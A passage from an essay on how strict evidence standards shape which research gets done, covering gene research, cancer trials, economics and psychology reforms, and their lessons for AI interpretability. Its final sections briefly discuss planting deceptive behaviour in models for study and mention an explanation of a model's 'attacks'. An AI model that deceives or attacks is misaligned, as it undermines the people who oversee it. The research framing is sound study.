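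Seeing a ruby reduced a group's earnings by about 5% and the share of hidden mountains it explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, seeing a ruby also made the group 56% less likely to find one. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference, and seeing a diamond helped a lot.

The gap between 5% and 56% can make this problem hard to spot in a real field. Rubies are valuable, so a group that settles for them does almost as well as before by the usual measure, even though it misses more than half of its big discoveries.

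Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, though the groups still explored less. When only one player could profit, the effect disappeared because latecomers had to look elsewhere.

### What happened with disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied the search for disease-causing genes, because a laboratory game can't show that scientists behave like this. Humans have over 19,000 protein-coding genes, and a scientist studying a disease can either keep working on a known candidate or look for a new one.

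In 1982, a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes very low HDL cholesterol. The finding drew attention away from other candidate genes, and researchers didn't identify the real cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, had a similar number of publications but only weak early leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

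To see whether this was typical, the team used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They sorted diseases by the best gene known by 2000, then checked what researchers had found by 2019. In the results section, which covers 5,519 diseases, those with a medium-value gene by 2000 were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only low-value genes, and the breakthrough came 1.7 years later on average. In the introduction, which mentions a sample of 3,864 diseases, the figures are 16 points and 2.8 years. Both sets of results show the same pattern, but the smaller estimates are safer to use.

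To address the possibility that the diseases with medium-value genes were simply harder, the team looked at which human genes have a version in mice. Those genes are cheaper to study, and they appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, an unusually large share of the genes with mouse versions are of medium value, presumably for reasons unrelated to how hard the disease is. Those diseases were more likely to get a medium-value discovery early, and they also had fewer breakthroughs, less exploration and longer delays.

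This is good evidence that convenience can affect what scientists discover, but the database's score partly depends on how many sources support a link, so it measures attention as well as biological importance. Some diseases may also have no better gene to find. Among only the diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, an early medium-value gene still meant a longer wait for the breakthrough, but not less exploration over the whole period.

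### Genes that were easy to study decades ago

The mouse comparison explains delays by convenience. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) asked how much of biologists' attention to genes convenience could predict. They collected 430 features of human genes and their products, such as length, electrical charge and abundance in different tissues, and used them to train a model to predict how many papers researchers had published on each gene.

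The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features therefore accounted for about 41% of the variation in the rankings (0.64 squared). Using just 15 of them gave a correlation of 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that each of the 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. For example, a protein is easier to work with if cells make it in large amounts.

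When the team added the number of publications on related genes in other organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the prediction now relies partly on how much attention researchers gave to related genes. Still, it fits the other signs of inertia. Genes that researchers had described by 1991 make up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

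Some of the 15 features may reflect importance as well as convenience. For example, if people rarely carry a damaging mutation in a gene, the body probably needs that gene. Stoeger and colleagues also found that the most studied genes were three to five times more likely than others to show such signs of importance, so biologists don't choose which genes to study arbitrarily.

The team predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene from the gene's features and the dates when researchers first described related genes in other organisms. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding 3,176 facts about links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Funding apparently depended more on how easy a gene had been to study in the past than on what was known about its role in disease.

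The original obstacles have since become much smaller. About 27% of the genes had no full publication of their own, but for 83% of those, public databases already held data that could start an investigation. Biologists could now study these genes, but mostly don't. The team estimated that studying every gene sufficiently would take at least five decades at the current pace.

### Where the neglected genes drop out

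Modern experiments can measure almost every gene at once. If scientists neglected some genes only because they couldn't measure them, these experiments should have ended the neglect. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which it persists.

Researchers first examined 148 studies that measured which genes become more or less active under some condition. Together, these studies identified 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, so the drop alone proves little. However, the 161 genes were much better studied than genes in general, while the 18,295 had received about an average amount of attention in the past. The difference remained when the researchers counted only one randomly chosen gene per abstract, and they found a similar pattern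 with three other kinds of experiment.

Later papers that cited these studies also concentrated mostly on well-known genes. So researchers find neglected genes in their results but drop them before they finish writing. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same pattern during the pandemic, when researchers had an urgent reason to follow new leads. Genes that the large experiments had identified still got no attention unless they were already well studied, although scientists had had little time to follow them up.

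Richardson and colleagues tested 45 explanations from earlier work and found that 33 were associated with researchers' choices of genes. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a well-known catalogue offered a plasmid for the gene, a ready-made piece of DNA that laboratories use to work with it. A plasmid may be available because the gene is already popular, since laboratories make materials for the genes they study.

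Fear of being ignored was a poor reason to avoid less-studied genes. Since 2001, papers on these genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. For large-scale experiments, the choice of genes made no clear difference to citations.

A standard of proof could also keep some genes out of papers. A gene on a list of results is only a candidate, and a careful team will want to confirm it with a second experiment. If nobody sells a reliable antibody for that gene's protein, the team may have to leave it out. Richardson and colleagues couldn't tell how often this happened, because they couldn't see at what point between the experiment and the finished paper a gene was dropped.

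They used an early version of their tool for finding neglected genes to choose one to follow up themselves, *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in ageing. This led them to discover that long genes become less active as animals age, and two other groups published similar findings within a few months.

### When the required evidence takes 18 years

Cancer research is the closest case of an evidence requirement changing what people study. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. For cancer, "effective" usually means patients live longer. Researchers can find that out quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year, but it takes much longer if most would survive for a decade.

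*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in the same year. A private company funded the first, which tested a drug on patients whose cancer had spread through the body. That trial took three years and followed patients for a median of about 13 months. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded the second, which tested a treatment for cancer that hadn't spread. It took 18 years and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years.

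Budish and colleagues counted the trials open to patients at each stage of cancer between 1973 and 2011.

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (has come back after treatment) | Few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (has spread to distant parts of the body) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised (has not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
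| Prevention | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients didn't weaken this association.

The sickest patients may be the most willing to try new drugs, or early cancers may offer scientists fewer ideas to test. To test these explanations, the team looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. Doctors can tell from blood counts and related measures whether a treatment for these cancers is working. The FDA accepts these measures as surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measures that stand in for the outcome people care about. In the team's sample of approved drugs, 92% of blood cancer drugs had relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of drugs for other cancers.

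For blood cancers, higher survival rates didn't go with fewer trials. These cancers had roughly twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, but the difference appeared only where a surrogate endpoint would shorten the wait for results. When survival was very poor, the two groups had similar numbers of trials. In those cases a company can show a survival benefit quickly anyway, so a surrogate endpoint saves little time. If blood cancers had more trials because they are easier to treat, they should have had more at every survival rate. Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting the wait by a year would increase research by 7–23%.

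Companies responded to the wait more strongly than public funders did. When the survival rate was 10 points higher, there were about 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the fall was 4.4 points larger for privately funded ones. One likely reason is that a US patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file for it when they invent a drug, so a long trial uses up most of the time in which they could profit. Companies may also care too much about quick returns, and the study can't separate the two causes.

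The history of cancer prevention drugs fits this account. At the time of the study, the FDA had approved six such drugs, and the evidence for each came from either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

The team estimated how much longer patients with other cancers would have lived if the wait had been as short as for blood cancers, by comparing how much survival improved for each group between 1973 and 2003. They calculated that the five-year survival rate for other cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which corresponds to about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that adds up to around 890,000 lost years of life.

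This is a rough figure. The team valued each year at $100,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or 70,000 to 1.7 million years. Shorter trials would also help patients even if companies had chosen perfectly, because good drugs would arrive sooner, so the figure doesn't measure how badly companies chose.

Regulators have reason to reject some quick measures. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA doesn't drive the disease, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. If regulators accepted such a measure, companies would run more trials without benefiting patients. Blood counts worked because doctors had good reason to think they tracked survival. A publicly funded study lasting decades identified blood pressure and cholesterol as warning signs of heart disease,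 and later trials helped confirm that drug companies could use them as surrogates.

### Ease of looking and strictness of proof

Most of these studies measure how easy a topic is to investigate, not how much evidence people demand before they accept an answer, so they are not direct evidence that strict standards narrow research. The two can change independently. A cheaper test makes a topic easier to investigate without lowering the standard of evidence, and a reviewer can demand more proof without making any topic easier or harder to explore.

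| Study | What made some topics more attractive | Did it measure strictness? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoelzemann and colleagues | People already knew that one option was fairly good | No. In the game, players could check every mountain equally well |
| Stoeger and colleagues | Some genes suited older methods, and researchers had described them early | No |
| Richardson and colleagues | Some genes already had a literature and laboratory materials | Not directly, though authors may have dropped genes they couldn't confirm |
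| Budish and colleagues | Companies could produce the required evidence sooner for some patients | Partly |

Even the cancer study is only a partial test. Regulators required broadly the same survival evidence for early and late cancers, but this evidence took far longer to collect for early ones, and companies moved away from them. This is the mechanism that critics of strict standards have in mind. But a surrogate endpoint changes both the speed of the evidence and its kind, so the study can't show what would happen if regulators only became more or less demanding. Testing that would require regulators to keep the same endpoint but ask for greater certainty, and researchers to record which trials companies then abandoned. The reforms that tightened standards in economics and psychology come closer to such a test.

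### When it makes sense to stay in the light

Starting with an easy problem can be the quickest way to solve a hard one. *In Defense of the Streetlight* (4 gravitons, 2019), by a physicist who mostly studies a theory that can't describe the real world, argues that scientists, unlike the drunkard looking for his keys under the streetlight, build technology. If you needed night-vision goggles to search a dark park, you would want to build them under the streetlight, where you can see the screws. They might not work well enough in the park at first, but by then you would know how to make goggles and could adjust them.

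Chemotherapy began with a cancer whose response to treatment was easy to measure. In 1948, Sidney Farber tested folic acid blockers on patients with leukaemia. According to a history that Budish and colleagues cite, he was drawn to leukaemia because blood counts were an accepted way to see whether a drug was working. His work helped lead to modern chemotherapy drugs, which doctors now use against many cancers that are harder to monitor.

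The argument depends on the tools working elsewhere and on researchers eventually using them there. Genetics has a mixed record on both. Work on mice, flies and yeast helped scientists discover many human genes, which fits the argument. But human genes with no counterpart in those organisms are still much less studied, even though better methods now exist. Hoelzemann and colleagues also found that a gene of medium value for one disease was only slightly more likely than a low-value gene to be a breakthrough for a related disease.

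Staying with a known project also makes sense when it is the best one, or when the alternatives are very unlikely to succeed. In the example with five people, suppose that only 5% of unknown projects have a high value instead of 20%, and more are worthless. A person who explored would then lose 4.65 on average, and the whole group would gain only 2.25, so all five should take the project they know. The case for exploring gets stronger as more people could use a discovery. With 50 people, the expected benefit would be 22.5, so someone should explore.

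AI interpretability researchers use models with deliberately planted behaviours as a kind of surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. They don't yet have studies, comparable to the heart studies, that test whether results on these models also hold for behaviours that weren't planted.

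## What happened when economics and psychology demanded stronger evidence

Economists and social psychologists have both raised their standards of proof, and researchers have since measured how their papers changed. Economists increasingly insisted on clear evidence of cause and effect from the late 1980s, and social psychologists began to insist on larger samples after 2011. Cheap data and fast computers arrived over the same decades, so the effects of the stricter standards are hard to isolate. These cases are still more relevant to interpretability than the cancer trials, because people in both fields had to prove more about subjects they already studied.

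### How economists came to rely on lotteries and cut-offs

Suppose an economist wants to know whether military service lowers men's later earnings. Comparing veterans with other men won't settle it, because the men who enlisted may already have had worse prospects. Economists can try to correct for such differences with a statistical model, but a reader who doubts the model has little reason to believe the answer.

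In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups should differ only by luck. When a trial isn't possible, economists look for a natural experiment, an event that sorted people almost at random for an unrelated reason. In 1990, Joshua Angrist used the US draft lottery from the Vietnam War to study veterans' earnings. Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, counts this study among the influential early examples, along with David Card's study of immigration, which relied on the sudden arrival of Cubans in the Mariel boatlift.

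The basic calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of service = difference in average earnings / difference in the share who served

As an invented example, suppose men whose lottery numbers came up earned $300 a year less on average than men whose numbers didn't, and were 20 percentage points more likely to serve. If the lottery affected earnings only through service, then serving reduced earnings by $300/0.2, or $1,500 a year.

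Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that this estimate is the average effect for men who served because of the draft lottery and otherwise wouldn't have, so it leaves out volunteers. Economists call it a local average treatment effect, or LATE. The estimate is credible for those men, but they may not be the people economists wanted to know about.

Two other designs became common. In regression discontinuity, economists compare people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the enrolment at which a school has to split a class in two. In difference-in-differences, they compare the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in a place that didn't, which is the subtraction suggested earlier for comparing two conferences.

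Economists call the spread of these methods the credibility revolution, and they say a study has good "identification" if it can separate the effect from other explanations. At least one journal openly made identification a condition of publication. *Identification is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Policy Relevance* (Pepinsky, 2012) quotes an interview in which the editors of the *World Bank Economic Review* named rigorous identification and policy relevance as their two main criteria. They added that "we cannot have credible policy recommendations without strong causal inference", a claim Pepinsky thought was wrong and dangerous.

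### The charge that clean methods choose the questions

Deaton (2010) explains in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* that randomised trials became popular in development economics partly because people doubted that other statistical methods could settle arguments about foreign aid. He was unhappy with the result. In a passage that Imbens quotes, he compares economists who estimate a local average treatment effect (LATE) to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The drunk at least knows that he is looking for his keys, whereas these economists control the light but "choose to let it fall where it may", then announce that whatever it shows is what they were looking for.

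Deaton also complained that the new standard wasn't as strict as it looked. *Instruments of development*, an earlier version of the paper, argues that experiments have no special ability to produce credible knowledge and often run into practical problems. It predicts that trials of individual projects won't lead to much scientific progress, though Deaton welcomed a recent move towards using experiments to test theories about why things work. By 2019, in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, he thought that years of experience had made the debate richer, and he called trials a useful tool but still not a gold standard.

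Christopher Ruhm described the trade-off more directly in *Shackling the Identification Police?*, suggesting that economists may sometimes give too much weight to confidence in a result and too little to the importance of its subject. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), the Nobel laureate George Akerlof argues more broadly that economists are rewarded for "hard" work but not "soft" work, and therefore ignore important problems that they can't approach in a hard way. Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as 'soft'* reports that economists view causal identification as particularly hard in this sense.

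In slides presenting the same argument, Akerlof gives two examples of what economists missed. One is the stories people tell themselves when making decisions, which sociologists learn about by spending time with those people. The other is the 2008 financial crisis, which involved finance, real estate and macroeconomics at once.

Hardness is different from strictness of proof. An economist can write a mathematically demanding model without offering evidence that it describes the world, and colleagues may still admire it. The economist Rasmusen summarises Akerlof's three explanations as pride in being more rigorous than neighbouring fields, the wish to look clever when seeking promotion, and the tendency of people who like hardness to become economists. The last resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that interpretability attracts people who like tidy mechanisms. If that tendency is the main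 cause, changing reviewers' standards wouldn't widen either field much.

### A defence that concedes the main point

Imbens, who helped develop LATE, accepts that economists may avoid questions they can't answer with an experiment, and calls this the main concern about the whole movement. His examples include the effects of macroeconomic policies and company mergers. He thinks it would be unfortunate if people neglected these questions because they insisted on "sometimes unattainable standards of internal validity". A study has internal validity if it measures cause and effect correctly for the people in it, and external validity if the answer also holds elsewhere.

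Scientists have sometimes established a cause without an experiment. Nearly everyone now accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody assigned people at random to smoke. But Imbens points out that the link took a long time to be generally accepted, and that the statistician Ronald Fisher, a pioneer of randomised experiments, doubted it for years. Researchers who study a question without an experiment can succeed, but they should expect to take longer to convince others.

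Imbens's defence depends on separating the choice of a question from the choice of a method. He thinks that once someone has chosen a question an experiment can answer, such as whether a training programme helps people find work, no other method is as reliable. Economists had learned this partly from the failure of their usual models. In 1986, Robert LaLonde tested those models against the results of a randomised trial of job training, and they did badly.

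Imbens then considers what a policymaker should do when no study answers the exact question. Suppose California is thinking of cutting class sizes by 10% and has only three studies, all from other places. The Tennessee study has the strongest internal validity because it was a randomised experiment. An Israeli study, which used regression discontinuity, ranks second. A Connecticut study used natural variation in the number of children in each year group, which is less secure, but its pupils are probably more like California's. Imbens considers all three useful. If a study found that pupils learned more in smaller classes, he would raise his estimate of the benefit in California by an amount that depended on the study's internal and external validity.

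That is a good answer to the objection that a LATE is useless because it describes the wrong people. It doesn't answer the complaint about topics, because a state can experiment with class size. Nobody could assemble three similar studies of what happens when a whole country changes its interest rates. Researchers can try to measure whether economists moved away from questions like that.

### What changed in economics papers

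Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2019), in *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics*, searched the full text of papers in applied microeconomics, which covers subjects such as work, health, schooling and particular markets, for words associated with particular methods. They searched 10,324 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation whose members circulate their work before publication, and 2,825 papers from the five leading economics journals.

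The share of papers that mention identification rose from about 4% to 50%. By the end of the period, over 40% of the NBER papers mentioned an experiment or one of the newer designs, such as difference-in-differences. These increases show that the field's expectations changed, but a word search can't measure how well the papers met them.

The new methods didn't replace the old ones. Economists increasingly used instrumental variables, the family of methods that includes the draft lottery calculation, along with several others. Currie and colleagues describe a "collage" approach, in which economists support one conclusion with several kinds of evidence. Structural models, which use explicit economic theory to describe people's choices, became less common in labour economics but more common in public economics and the study of industries.

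Economists also began to write more about why effects occur. The share of NBER papers that discuss mechanisms rose from about 20% to about 60%, and in the leading journals it passed 70%. Currie and colleagues suggest that editors either choose such papers or push authors to add a discussion of mechanisms. Deaton had accused the movement of trying to avoid thinking about how and why things work. Judging by these figures, its members came to think about this more, or at least to write about it more.

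Those figures describe methods, but the mix of topics also changed. Applied microeconomics grew from 55–60% of papers in the five leading journals in 2004 to about 75% in 2019. We would expect this growth if strict standards favoured some subjects over others, because lotteries and cut-offs are easier to find in schools and hospitals than in whole economies. But large government and company datasets also became available in these years, and they would have attracted people to applied microeconomics anyway.

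In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) used a language model to extract the claims in 44,852 working papers from across economics, written between 1980 and 2023. They ran the extraction nine times and kept the claims that appeared in at least four runs. They counted a claim as causal only if the paper supported it with an experiment, difference-in-differences or a similar design, and classed all other claims, including those based on theory or simple correlation, as non-causal.

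Causal claims made up 7.7% of the average paper's claims in 1990, 8.6% in 2000 and 31.7% in 2020. The increase varied greatly by field.

| Field | Average share of causal claims before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 9.7% | 41.9% |
| Urban | 9.0% | 37.4% |
| Development | 6.9% | 37.2% |
| Finance | 6.6% | 22.1% |
| Macroeconomics | 6.3% | 12.9% |

If economists had met the new standard mainly by leaving macroeconomics for health, most of the trend should disappear once the mix of fields is held constant. Garg and Fetzer made that adjustment, and the trend shrank by only about 7%. Economists mostly produced more causal evidence within the fields where they already worked. (The trend almost vanishes if one also adjusts for the methods in each paper, but it was bound to, because the methods are what make a claim causal.)

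Economists can change topics without changing fields. A labour economist, for example, could move from asking why wages are so unequal to asking how one state's minimum wage affected its restaurants. Garg and Fetzer get a little closer to topics by ranking economic concepts by how central they are in two networks, one of non-causal claims and one of causal claims. The mix of monetary and fiscal policy and the concept of equilibrium rank lower in the causal network than in the non-causal one, while property law and the behaviour of firms rank higher. Inflation, wages and growth rank about the same in both.

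Among the most central concepts, more fall than rise, which means economists have less causal evidence on much of what they still discuss most. Theory's share of all papers fell from 51% in 1980 to 28% in 2023, but half of macroeconomics papers are still theoretical.

Journals did seem to reward the new kind of evidence. About 11% of the working papers were published in one of the five leading journals. Papers with twice as many causal claims were 1.36 percentage points more likely to be published there, and papers with twice as many new causal links, meaning ones nobody had claimed before, were 1.71 points more likely. Extra non-causal claims had no such association, and papers with more new non-causal links were cited less. In terms of the earlier model of project choice, original ideas were rewarded more when they came with a clean design.

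These comparisons adjust only for the year, so they may partly reflect which fields the leading journals prefer. They also don't show which projects economists gave up. The mix of fields explains little of the change in economists' working papers, but the mix in the leading journals shifted noticeably. Strict standards may therefore have influenced which subjects reached those journals more than which subjects economists studied. This is only a guess, because the two studies cover different years and define fields differently.

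### What social psychologists gave up for larger samples

In 2011, three psychologists started a long argument about false positives, which are findings of effects that don't exist. One remedy was to demand more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting an effect that does exist. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

participants needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

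Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold. A difference of half a standard deviation requires 64 people in each group, and a quarter requires 256. Because halving the effect quadruples the required sample, a rule about power is hardest to meet for researchers who study small effects.

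Four leading social psychology journals adopted new expectations about statistical power, mostly between 2012 and 2015. Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019), in *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016*, predicted that researchers would pay for larger samples by saving money elsewhere. They could run studies online instead of in a laboratory, or ask people about their behaviour instead of observing it. Five trained students who didn't know the predictions coded 1,300 studies from 466 articles.

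| Year | Average number of participants | Studies run entirely online | Studies using only self-reports | Studies per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 117 | 6.0% | 46.1% | 2.22 |
| 2011 | 120 | 11.4% | 38.8% | 2.55 |
| 2016 | 179 | 43.9% | 58.5% | 3.15 |
| 2018 | 195 | 49.8% | 68.0% | 3.48 |

The averages count any sample above 500 as 500 so that a few very large studies don't distort them. The figures for 2009 and 2018 come from only two of the four journals, so 2011 and 2016 are the safest years to compare. From 2011 to 2016, the average sample size grew by about half, the share of online studies nearly quadrupled, and self-reports went from a minority of studies to a majority.

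Researchers put more studies in each article, although putting in fewer would also have saved money. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 306 participants per article in 2011 and 564 in 2016. Researchers who wanted to publish as often as before needed many more participants, and online questionnaires were the cheapest way to get them. Studies with larger samples were more likely to be online (a correlation of 0.36) and to use only self-reports (0.22).

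Reviewers could easily see the size of a sample, so psychologists used larger ones. They put less effort into making studies resemble real behaviour, which was harder to score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts something like this.

Differences between the journals make this more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* didn't stress statistical power in its editorial guidelines until 2016, too late to affect the articles it published that year. Its share of studies that relied only on self-reports didn't change between 2011 and 2016, while the share at the other journals rose. By 2018, most of the difference had disappeared. Sassenberg and Ditrich offer the late guidelines only as a possible explanation, and one journal could differ from three others by chance. Still, this is the closest either field comes to a rule introduced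 at different times in different places, and behaviour changed in the expected order.

The overall trend may have other causes. Online recruitment became easier and more respectable after 2011, and psychologists may have lost faith in some behavioural measures after well-known experiments failed to replicate. Gagné and Franzen (2023) think the replication crisis, new technology and the pandemic together sped up the move online. The pandemic can't explain changes that had happened by 2018, but the technology could explain a good deal.

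Psychologists also worried that their field was studying behaviour less, for reasons that had little to do with statistical power. In *Is psychology still a science of behaviour?*, Fradera (2018) contrasts modern questionnaires with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people had to decide whether to go on giving what they believed were electric shocks. At the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, self-reports were more common in 2016 than in 1982, and direct observation was rarer. It isn't clear how much of that change happened before the reforms. In Sassenberg and Ditrich's sample, at least, reliance on self-reports was falling between 2009 and 2011, so the later rise doesn't simply continue an existing trend.

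None of this evidence measures topics directly. Sassenberg and Ditrich expect topics to follow methods, because a psychologist who can afford only questionnaires will eventually ask questions that suit questionnaires. They point out that research on small groups had almost disappeared by 1990, partly because it was so expensive. That happened long before anyone raised the standard for statistical power, so high costs can shrink a subject on their own, and a stricter standard adds to those costs.

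Craig Anderson and colleagues made a similar prediction in *The MTurkification of Social and Personality Psychology*. The title refers to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay. The researchers found a sharp increase in brief online studies in leading journals and warned that competition for jobs and grants could eliminate important areas of research.

Eli Finkel, Paul Eastwick and Harry Reis objected more generally to treating replicability as the measure of good science. They also want psychologists to make discoveries, study things that matter, and get results that hold outside the laboratory, and they argue that a practice that helps with one aim can harm another. They favour larger samples, but participants and money used to make one estimate extremely precise aren't available for a different study.

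More recent work hasn't settled whether topics changed. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* processed 57,909 articles from 12 journals, a far larger sample than Sassenberg and Ditrich's. It tracked features that a computer can find in a published article, such as power analyses, confidence intervals and median sample sizes. None of these would show, for example, a shift from studying cruelty to studying opinions about cruelty.

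### Approving a study before anyone knows the result

One reform, the registered report, made psychology stricter in a different way. Researchers submit their question and method before they have any results. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, explains that reviewers first judge whether the question is important and whether the method is good enough to answer it. If the reviewers approve both, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers carry it out as proposed.

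Critics feared that registered reports would be careful but dull. To test this, Soderberg and colleagues (*Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, 2021) asked 353 researchers to review 29 published registered reports from psychology and neuroscience and 57 ordinary papers for comparison. Each reviewer rated one registered report and one ordinary paper. The difference between the ratings could range from −4 to +4, with positive numbers favouring the registered report.

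| Criterion | Average difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the method | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.35 |
| Rigour of the analysis | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.34 |
| Overall quality | 0.66 | 0.30 to 1.02 |
| Creativity | 0.22 | −0.14 to 0.58 |
| Novelty | 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.49 |

Reviewers thought the registered reports were clearly more rigorous than the other papers and about as new and creative. A small loss of novelty is possible, since the interval reaches −0.24, but a large one looks unlikely. This is the best evidence in psychology against the idea that more rigorous research has to be less original.

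The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) is weaker evidence about the choice of topics than about rigor. Researchers had volunteered to write registered reports, so they may have been unusually careful or have had questions that suited the format. The paper describes the study as observational, and the center's researchers later proposed a randomised trial of the format. Reviewers also saw only finished papers, so their ratings couldn't reflect any ideas that psychologists had dropped for being too vague to plan in advance.

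The timing of the review probably matters as much as its strictness. Under the usual system, a psychologist who tries something risky can lose a year's work if the result is unclear. With a registered report, that risk ends once reviewers accept the plan. In the earlier model of project choice, the higher bar made the diffuse project too risky. If reviewers agreed on the definition and method before the work began, a rejected proposal would take up only a few weeks of the researcher's time, and the researcher could choose another project.

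### How far the comparison with interpretability goes

When economists raised their standards, most of them already trusted one method for the questions it suited. Job-training trials had also shown them how badly some alternatives could perform. Interpretability researchers are in a weaker position. They still disagree about what faithfulness means, and Drori found that a search for small circuits could produce a convincing one for a task the model had never learned. If reviewers insisted on tests like these, researchers could stop studying some subjects, as Deaton feared would happen in economics, without getting the reliable answers that Imbens thought justified the loss.

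Interpretability also faces different obstacles from economics. An economist can't assign mergers to companies at random, but an interpretability researcher can randomly choose changes to almost any part of a model and rerun it a thousand times. Intervening is easy, but knowing what to measure is hard, because nobody has a good score for deception. This is closer to the problem in psychology, where researchers could always recruit more people but had trouble observing what they cared about.

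Economics is probably too optimistic a guide for interpretability research. Health economists could meet the new standard without changing fields because hospitals and insurance schemes provided plenty of natural experiments. Researchers studying deception may not find an equivalent. The harm-pressure study and the re-runs by the UK's AI Security Institute are encouraging, but each team had to find its own way to turn a vague question into a testable one.

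Peer review had more force in economics and psychology than it does in interpretability, which has no widely enforced standards. Social psychology journals wrote down their expectations, and some economics editors announced theirs. The changes in those fields are therefore a better guide to what might happen if interpretability conferences adopted firm rules than to why researchers have studied small circuits so far.

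The psychology results suggest that stricter standards could change how interpretability researchers study a topic even if the topic stays the same. Suppose a conference required every claim about deception to hold across 1,000 prompts and five models. Few teams could collect that many real incidents, but they could have one language model write the prompts and another judge the answers, and plant the behaviour in five small models. The papers would still be about deception and would have much larger samples, but they would be further from the misbehaviour that prompted the research, much as psychologists moved from watching people to asking them questions. The planted deception would need to resemble real deception, just as a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial needs to track survival.

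Interpretability researchers can use self-reports too, and asking a model why it did something takes far less work than finding out from its internals. Anthropic relied on Claude's self-reports in an explanation of its models' attacks that it later withdrew. A rule based only on the number of models or prompts would encourage more use of self-reports.

Reviewers could avoid some of this by judging the plan first, as they do for registered reports. A team studying deception would submit its definition, prompts, controls and the result that would prove it wrong. Reviewers could argue about whether the shop assistant's false statement counts as a lie before the team spent months analysing it, and couldn't reject the study later because they disliked the definition. Exploratory work of the kind Olah and Jermyn defend wouldn't fit, because people who are still working out what to look for can't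 say in advance how they will test it.

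## What errors looser standards let through

Anyone who argues for looser standards in interpretability has to count the false findings those standards would let through as well as the true ones. Researchers in most fields can only guess how many false findings there would be, but interpretability researchers can build a network that has learned nothing, analyse it in the usual way, and see whether they still get an explanation.

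### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan measures so many spots that some will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance.

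Correcting for the number of patterns tested would remove weak correlations like these. But some results are far better than chance and still reflect nothing the model has learned. To catch those, the team proposes repeating the analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't need hundreds of copies.

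The team used 100 random copies to recheck three kinds of probe. On film reviews, probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test did not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The third probe predicted a place's location from its name, using Pythia, a small language model. It explained about 45% of the variation in location before the name had passed through any layers, and still explained about 38% after random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than random ones, so that finding held up, but much of the apparent "world map" was already in the initial representations of the words.

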